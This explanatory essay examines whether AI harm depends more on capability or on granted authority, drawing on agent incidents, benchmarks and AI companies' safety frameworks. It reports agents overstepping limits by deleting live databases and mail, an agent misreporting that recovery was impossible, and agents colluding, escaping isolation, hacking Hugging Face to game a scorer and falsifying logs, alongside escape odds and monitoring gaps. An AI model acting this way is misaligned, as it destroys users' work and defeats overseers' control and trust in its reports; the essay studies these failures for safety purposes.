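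Much of the article concerns public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

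Leaders of rival companies publicly took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover, which he calls the "silent consensus", is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

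Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and that he said recursive self-improvement might need limits.

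All these companies compete for customers and public trust, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they will do. The positions are also closer to each other than the quotations suggest, since nobody quoted wants unelected machines to rule and all of them sell systems that make decisions for people.

Castro describes Amodei's reply as separating AI that governs people from AI that performs tasks for them. The distinction is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear in a benefits office. Michigan's fraud software performed the task of checking records, but its findings also determined whose wages the state could take. The driving analogy has another weakness. Cars cover millions of comparable miles, so statisticians can measure how often they crash, but nobody can run a national economy repeatedly under comparable conditions to see whether an AI system does it better.

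### Are past accidents a fair sample?

The accidents from 1979 to 2024 are weak evidence that authority matters more than intelligence. Crude systems caused all of them, but almost all the systems put in charge of anything important were crude, so the record would look much the same even if capable systems were far more dangerous.

Hypothetical figures show why the accident record is weak evidence about whether capable systems are more dangerous than simple ones. Suppose simple systems ran for a combined million years and had 100 serious accidents, or one every 10,000 years. Suppose capable systems ran for a combined 1,000 years and had none. At the same accident rate, the expected number would be 0.1, so having none would be unsurprising. Even if capable systems were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be only one, and there would be a 37% chance of having none.

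The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only accidents. Autopilots and automatic brakes have wide authority and usually work, but the sample leaves out the years when they operated without incident. It therefore can't show how much a given increase in authority raises the chance of harm.

Most of the damage was also bounded, and some of it was recoverable. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 2010, and Australia repaid the Robodebt money. The deaths of 346 people in the two 737 MAX crashes were irreversible, but regulators could ground the remaining aircraft. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that would resist being stopped, so past success at stopping machines that did not resist is poor evidence about them.

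Near misses could fill some of the gaps, but they are hard to count. The figure of 147 possible threats evaluated by American command posts is public because two senators investigated. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the Norwegian rocket alarm was. Even with better archives, historians would find few full nuclear wars started by false alarms, however high the risk was, because such a war might leave nobody to write its history.

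The accidents prove that a system can do great harm with very little intelligence, since one clear case is enough to show this, but they can't prove that more intelligence would add little to the danger.

### Competition and the time it takes to test

Withholding authority until a system proves reliable takes time, and a competitor may not wait. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its AI agent makes a disastrous error in fewer than one job in 10,000. If the jobs are independent, the agent must complete about 30,000 in a row without such an error. At 100 jobs a day, the test takes 300 days, so a rival that skips it gains most of a year.

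The rival may also go unpunished for a long time. If the true rate is one disaster in 100,000 jobs, the rival can expect to work for 1,000 days, nearly three years, before its first disaster. By then the careful company may have lost its customers. Competition therefore punishes frequent, visible errors much better than rare catastrophes.

Earlier cases show the same pressure. Boeing left the automatic system out of the pilots' manual partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. A cryptocurrency exchange that demands more collateral than its rivals risks losing business. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons applies the same reasoning to war, where a side that waits for proof of reliability could lose.

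Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer for many industries. They point out that doctors who use AI still face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, which discourage them from handing over their decisions. Self-driving cars give this argument some support. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis just over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Waymo, which was more cautious, kept expanding. In both accidents the victim was easy to identify and a single company was clearly involved. Liability is much less effective against harm that builds up across thousands of companies, as in Critch and Russell's story, because no court can trace it to one of them.

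## AI agents with access to live systems

People now give AI agents access to their e-mail, files and company databases. Their failures are some of the best evidence on how much permissions matter. Most of these failures support the view that harm depends on access, but a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with it.

### From text to action

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when another program, often called a harness, acts on some of that text. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that deletes a message. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and details such as which message to delete. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces output with no tool request.

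To act on someone's account, an agent needs a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login). A token works the same way whether a person, a script or a model sends it. Many agents can also run commands on a computer, so they can use any credential stored there, including ones nobody meant to give them.

An instruction such as "ask before you delete anything" is part of the text the model reads. It makes a deletion less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, the harness carries it out. An enforced limit can stop a request after the model has made it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a separate program between the agent and its tools that checks each request and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. The service can also refuse the request, for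 example if the agent's login can read mail but not delete it. A limit that exists only in the instructions resembles Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which nobody had connected to the system that sent orders.

Instructions are also less precise than permissions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software clearly defines what a user may and may not do, while an agent has to work out its authority from everyday language. For example, "Sort out my inbox" might or might not include deleting emails.

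### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from a customer's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. In July 2025 the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

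Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and no mode that let a customer discuss plans without the agent being able to change things. The agent also had full access to the live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use, although SaaStr had assumed there were two.

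A backup existed, but the agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery. *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* (heise online, 2025) reports that Lemkin later described the project as a demonstration app with real data in it and estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work.

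Many news stories repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is itself generated text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible, as quoted in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit then separated the test and live databases. According to its current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live data but can't change the original. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because when a customer publishes a new version of an app, changes the agent has made to the structure of the test database, such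 as removing a column, also apply to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer to approve them, so this safeguard depends on the customer reading the warning.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small computer at home. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* (2026). The agent began deleting messages. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which one of its commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

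Yue sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes by hand. The agent had received her messages as more text to read, so they could only ask it to stop. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded.

Yue had tested the agent on a smaller inbox, and it did well enough to earn her trust. She believes the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. If that happened here, the test could not have revealed the problem, because the smaller inbox never triggered compaction.

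The agent later wrote that it had violated Yue's instruction. But she had just told it what it had done wrong, so its statement doesn't show whether it still had the instruction while deleting the messages. The damage was probably reversible, because Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

### PocketOS and a forgotten token, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in a single request that took nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Reports that relied only on his account overstate the loss.

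The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live databases.

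Judging from what the agent wrote afterwards, it had two relevant instructions, which were never to guess and not to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps versions of code, so the second instruction, read literally, didn't cover deleting a database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The company recovered all the data. Deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours, but those requested directly by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway keeps separate copies off site for disasters. Until the recovery, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old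 backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records and e-mails while customers arrived to collect cars.

Crane says every Railway token had full control of an account, but Abdelwahab says that some were limited to one workspace or project, and that this one was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's set-up process made that kind the easiest to create. Railway is the better authority on what it offered, but its narrower tokens mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS's web addresses and database belonged to the same project, a narrower token might still have been able to delete the database, so the 48-hour delay would have been the more reliable protection.

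| Incident | Instruction in words | Access the agent had | A limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | Any change to the only database | A separate live database |
| OpenClaw | Suggest deletions, then wait | Deleting any message | A login that can only read mail |
| PocketOS | Don't guess; no destructive git commands | Everything in the Railway account | A delay before deletion takes effect |

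None of the limits in the last column requires a better model. Crane stresses that he was using a leading model, to answer anyone who thinks he should have bought a better one. Still, a more careful agent might have checked what it was about to delete, or asked first. Three incidents can't show how often this happens, since people rarely post about the jobs that go well.

The limits have drawbacks too. An agent that can only read mail leaves the tedious work of deleting it to its owner. Railway's instant deletion had suited its customers' ordinary scripts for years. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it is supposed to have.

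### AuthorizationBench, a test of staying within permission

Zhang and colleagues designed AuthorizationBench, which appeared in October 2026, to measure how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing stops them. They built 44 simulated tasks from real cases of agents overstepping, then made 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

Each task specifies what the user asks for, what counts as finishing, and which actions exceed the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum, then reports the correct fix. This completes the task, but nobody allowed the agent to post from the user's account.

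The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. An agent in the test can delete files it isn't authorized to delete, but it can always finish the job without doing so. The results therefore measure how likely agents are to exceed their authority when their access allows it. They don't show how much damage the same agents would do behind working access controls.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort, meaning how much text the model works through before it acts. Each ran in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations with 286 runs each, or 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

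Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Condition | Share of runs that overstepped | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping causes direct harm / no direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% | No |
| Malicious text urges it / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% | Yes |
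| Agent consulted the user first / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% | Yes |

Agents that were better at the tasks were not more likely to stay in bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks but overstepped at quite different rates. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. Agents sometimes overstepped without finishing the task. When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

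The finding about malicious text is surprising, because security research on agents concentrates on attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user allowed. If so, an agent could resist an attacker's planted command and still exceed the user's permission because of a routine error message.

The test does not fully support their claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Every task is based on a known failure and includes something that could lead the agent to overstep, so the rate for everyday jobs is probably lower. But the test counts only actions listed in advance, and its tasks have a five-minute deadline, so it may miss problems that take hours to develop.

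Even the best combination would be a weak safeguard by itself. If an agent oversteps in 10.5% of tasks as awkward as these, the chance that it gets through ten of them cleanly is

0.895¹⁰ ≈ 33%.

Agents consulted the user in about a third of runs, and the lower rate in those runs remains after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. But the researchers didn't assign agents to ask, so those runs may have differed in other ways. The simulated user was also ideal, because it refused every proposal that exceeded the original request.

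### Real users approve more than simulated ones

In August 2026 Yan ran an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

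| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes when asked. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the group's shortfall was still statistically significant compared with requiring approval for every action, but not compared with the model's review.

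Part of the high approval rate is a selection effect. People who strongly objected to an agent reading their messages could choose "never", which removed them from the group that saw the prompt. This can't explain the whole result, because the "never" rules blocked only 31 actions and the group still let more actions through overall. Yan's data don't show why, but people may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger.

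Some of this may not count as failure. Once a user approves the lounge pass, the agent has the authority to buy it, and some people may have wanted one. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call still leaves a gap between the 32% of excessive actions people approved when they decided on everything and the 61% they approved under their own rules. The study used no real money or messages, and Yan filled up the third group late in recruitment without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

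Rules in plain language are also hard to enforce. To apply "never delete", a program has to recognise which tools delete things. Yan built one using a language model and tested it on 120 tools. When the user's rule was "never", it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan didn't use this program in the experiment with people, and instead classified the 18 actions by hand. A real product would need a similar program, and the user's rules would then be only as reliable as the model that interprets them.

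### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The deletions of 2025 and 2026 fit the view that permissions determine harm. In each, the agent used access that someone had carelessly left open, and narrower permissions or a delay would have contained the damage. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, is the strongest evidence against relying on that view, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents confined.

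The main public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra are members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of their skill at exploiting software flaws. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others an internal model that the investigators call highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation.

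Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Some looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and eventually ran their own commands on its servers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

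The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so they hadn't misunderstood the instructions. The agents joined because they thought it would help the other agents. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. The investigators also describe one agent that refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious.

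GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, later had the lowest rate of overstepping in AuthorizationBench. That benchmark gives an agent five minutes, a solvable task and a user who answers questions. These agents worked for much longer, often on tasks with no honest solution, and were in contact with hundreds of other agents. A good score on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave under those conditions.

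### Do permissions still bound the harm?

OpenAI hadn't authorised the agents to talk to one another, let alone to attack another company. As in the deletion incidents, their access was wider than their authority, but here the agents gained the extra access themselves by finding weaknesses and login details that someone had left exposed online. A less skilled agent with the same permissions would probably have stayed within the access OpenAI gave it, so capability contributed to this harm far more directly than it did to the deletions.

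Someone who puts permissions first can reply that the isolation was badly built. Close the gap that let the agents communicate, and the attack as it happened could not have started. This is a fair description of the cause, but it's less useful as a plan, because OpenAI would have had to find the gap before the agents did. Suppose each agent independently has a chance *q* of finding a way out. With *n* agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

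1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each agent's chance of escaping, *q*, is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents escapes is about 70%. Reducing *q* tenfold lowers this to about 11%, but running ten times as many agents raises it back to 70%. Real agents aren't independent, and communication made these ones more dangerous because hundreds could use what one discovered. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the group's results even with much more time.

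The events also lend some support to the power-seeking argument, that systems will acquire access and resources as a step towards almost any goal. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and breaking into another company's servers looked like a way to do it. But the evidence falls well short of the argument's conclusion, because the investigators found agents trying to fool a scorer and no plan to take lasting control of anything.

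This case weakens another safeguard, the records of what agents do. At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the logs contained small falsifications, such as one command recorded in place of another. The agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, but the false entries would also mislead a person reading the log.

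The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which the company has described separately.

Some limits did hold. In the period the investigators studied, the agents never found a way to alter logs already written, although many of them tried. The attack faded by the morning of 12 July, partly because it had revealed little about the scorer and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators. Ending a run stops an agent however capable it is, but it did less to stop the group, because newcomers could read the message board and continue the earlier agents' work.

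## AI companies' safety frameworks and what triggers them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own test, so no customer had set their permissions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had written policies on dangerous models. These safety frameworks set out in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards, usually when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability measured by testing. A model's permissions and access play a smaller but growing part.

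### How capability became the trigger

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company began trying one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That company was Anthropic, whose original policy matched levels of capability to the protections each one required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time.

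OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Google's first version set "critical capability levels" in four areas, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

Some early promises have since weakened. OpenAI at first ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate protection. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its more demanding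 recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

The companies have also found it hard to decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic originally included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

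### The versions in force in December 2026

The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has been promising since August to revise its framework. The table compares all three on the same questions.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
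|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a safeguard? | A "capability or usage threshold" (section 1) | A High or Critical rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement (the "Tracked Categories") | Reaching a set capability level (the overview's list of core components) |
| Do tools and permissions count? | Yes, in one threshold of four: "extensive access to sensitive assets" (section 1, third row) | Only in judging what a model could do with them (the definition of Critical cyber capability) | Not as a trigger (same list) |
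| Does use inside the company count? | Yes (section 1, third row; section 3.1 on internal models) | Yes, with safeguards during development for Critical models (the rules on Critical capability) | Yes, for large internal uses of models that can automate AI research (the rules on that capability) |
| Would a weak model with great powers be covered? | Only if it could also deceive people and raise the odds of a global catastrophe (section 1, third row) | No, because it would not reach High | No, because it would not reach a capability level |
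| Who checks? | The chief executive and a designated officer decide; outsiders review some reports (sections 3.4 and 3.6) | Company leaders decide on an internal group's advice, and a board committee oversees them (the section on governance) | Mainly the company itself (the section on governance) |

Anthropic's third threshold comes closest to treating authority as a trigger. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for pursuing goals and for subterfuge. A model can therefore cross it without being exceptionally capable, if the company gives it enough access. Anthropic used the same idea in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the threat of a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions.

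Google's April 2026 revision added a lower tier of capability levels, which brings less capable models under some scrutiny, but the trigger is still capability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, supports the new tier but calls the governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

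In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, normally learn of a risk decision after the chief executive has made it. They must approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is compulsory when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. The trust can also require a review of any risk report, so an outside check does not depend entirely on the company's own assessment of its models. Anthropic's *Risk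 Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is helping to judge its own safety.

### Dangerous knowledge needs no permission

Biological weapons are the best reason for putting capability ahead of authority. A model that only answers questions has no access to a laboratory and no authority to act, but its answers could help someone make a weapon.

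Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a million wants to make a biological weapon. That is 100 people. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone, the expected number of successes is

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01.

If a more capable model raises each person's chance to one in 100, the expected number becomes

100 × 1/100 = 1.

These figures are invented. The model has no authority in either case, so the hundredfold increase comes entirely from its capability. Least privilege would not help because there are no privileges to remove. A filter that blocked the model's help for 99 of the 100 people would reduce the expected number to about 0.02.

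In a September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one.

Permissions still matter here, but they are granted to the user rather than the AI system. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two sets of safeguards, and gives direct access to the version with looser safeguards, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted people and organisations. A vaccine researcher may need answers that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and vetting lets the company provide them without removing the filter for everyone.

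Developers can also test this kind of safeguard before relying on it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to search for ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic compared the results with those of outsiders it had paid to find weaknesses between April and September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of matching or beating them. This is encouraging, though a test against known methods can't rule out that someone will find a new one.

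### What a test before release can establish

A developer can give a model every relevant tool and test whether it can break into a well-protected network. If the model fails even with the best tools and a serious effort to help it succeed, a customer is unlikely to make it capable of such an attack by granting it more permissions. One set of tests can therefore cover millions of later uses that the developer will never see.

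In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. It judged that the model, Astra, "with the right tools and access", could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating assumes generous conditions, regardless of the access a particular customer gives the model.

The reasoning works for harms that require a rare ability, but not for deleting a customer's database, which almost any agent can do with the right login. The developer would learn nothing useful from testing whether the model can delete files, because the answer is always yes.

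Even rare abilities can be hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

One part of its current threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research, and if the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, a ninefold gain altogether. Progress at *a* times the normal rate then produces a gain of

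9ᵃ,

so doubling the rate gives 9² = 81 times in a year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how hard it became to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In the ninefold example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

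On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors in a regulatory filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to act on a forecast. Acting early is sensible when the evidence arrives late, but outsiders cannot test a forecast the way they can test a model, and Anthropic has not published enough for them to check its forecast.

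### Customers' permissions and stolen models

A developer usually doesn't know what access its customers will grant. An agent running on Claude deleted PocketOS's database using a token that was stored in an unrelated file and had permission to delete data. Anthropic had not created the token, stored it there or set its permissions. No capability test would have revealed that the token existed, where it was stored or what it could do.

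AI developers can influence the permissions their models are given. Anthropic and OpenAI make the software through which many agents act, and they choose its default settings. For example, Anthropic made auto mode, which is less closely supervised, the default in Claude Code. The officer who runs Anthropic's safety policy must also review major contracts for consistency with it, so the company can ask large customers what they plan to connect to the model. It cannot ask every small business, but it can make narrow permissions easier to choose than broad ones.

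The risk of theft is a stronger reason to guard the most capable models most closely. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards and choose its permissions. So can anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. A customer's spending limit doesn't apply to a stolen copy. The latest version of Google's framework raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

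Someone who steals a model's weights does not also get the access its customers gave it. If the model ran a bank's payments, the thief would still need a login to the bank, or a model skilled enough to break in, to do similar damage. This is a good reason to put capability first when deciding how to protect weights, but not to ignore permissions in ordinary use.

### A modest model in charge of ambulances

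Suppose a city uses a small, cheap model to rank emergency calls. The model has little knowledge of biology and can't hack or do useful AI research. If it handles 2,000 calls a day and wrongly sends one in 1,000 to the back of the queue, it delays two urgent cases a day, or 730 a year.

This model would not trigger any of the three frameworks. OpenAI and Google would find no dangerous capability. The city's heavy reliance on the model meets part of Anthropic's third threshold, but the model has no capacity for subterfuge and could not plausibly contribute to a global catastrophe. OpenAI also limits its framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if all 730 patients died, the first year's toll would fall short of that.

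Most of the accidents from 1979 to 2024 would also be too small to trigger the frameworks. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and Knight Capital lost about $460 million. A nuclear war started by a false alarm would easily be severe enough, but the frameworks would still have missed NORAD's computers. Those computers had no dangerous capability for a test to find, and the danger came from what people might do with their output.

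This omission is at least partly deliberate. The companies wrote the frameworks for catastrophes, and Anthropic says it handles other harms through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. A developer also cannot inspect every emergency service that uses its models, whereas the city can test the system on past calls and keep a dispatcher in charge. But someone has to require the city to do so, and a framework that starts with dangerous capabilities won't impose that requirement. The EU's Code of Practice and the Loss of Control Playbook put more emphasis on a system's access and permissions.

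### The developer's own agents

An AI company that uses its own agents internally is both developer and deployer, so its staff decide which files the agents can read, which computers they can use and whether they can reach the internet. The argument that developers don't control permissions therefore doesn't apply to this internal use, where agents may have some of the most valuable access, including to the code and data that shape the next model.

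When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it said the main threat from models able to automate AI research was sabotage from within, which does not require stealing the models' weights. In its August 2026 risk report, the company considered catastrophic harm from most forms of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) less likely when customers use its models than when Anthropic does.

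OpenAI made the clearest recent change after the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and advanced training, where models can combine great ability with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks, but had not monitored every run that used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. It monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools.

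For most models, OpenAI's rule applies only when a model has both a certain level of capability and access to tools. The rule is similar to Anthropic's third threshold, although OpenAI has put it into practice before revising its framework. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly, cut standing privileges and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

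Under OpenAI's new monitoring, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. The monitoring may well catch a slow attack like the one on Hugging Face, which developed over days, but OpenAI depends on the isolation holding to prevent faster harm.

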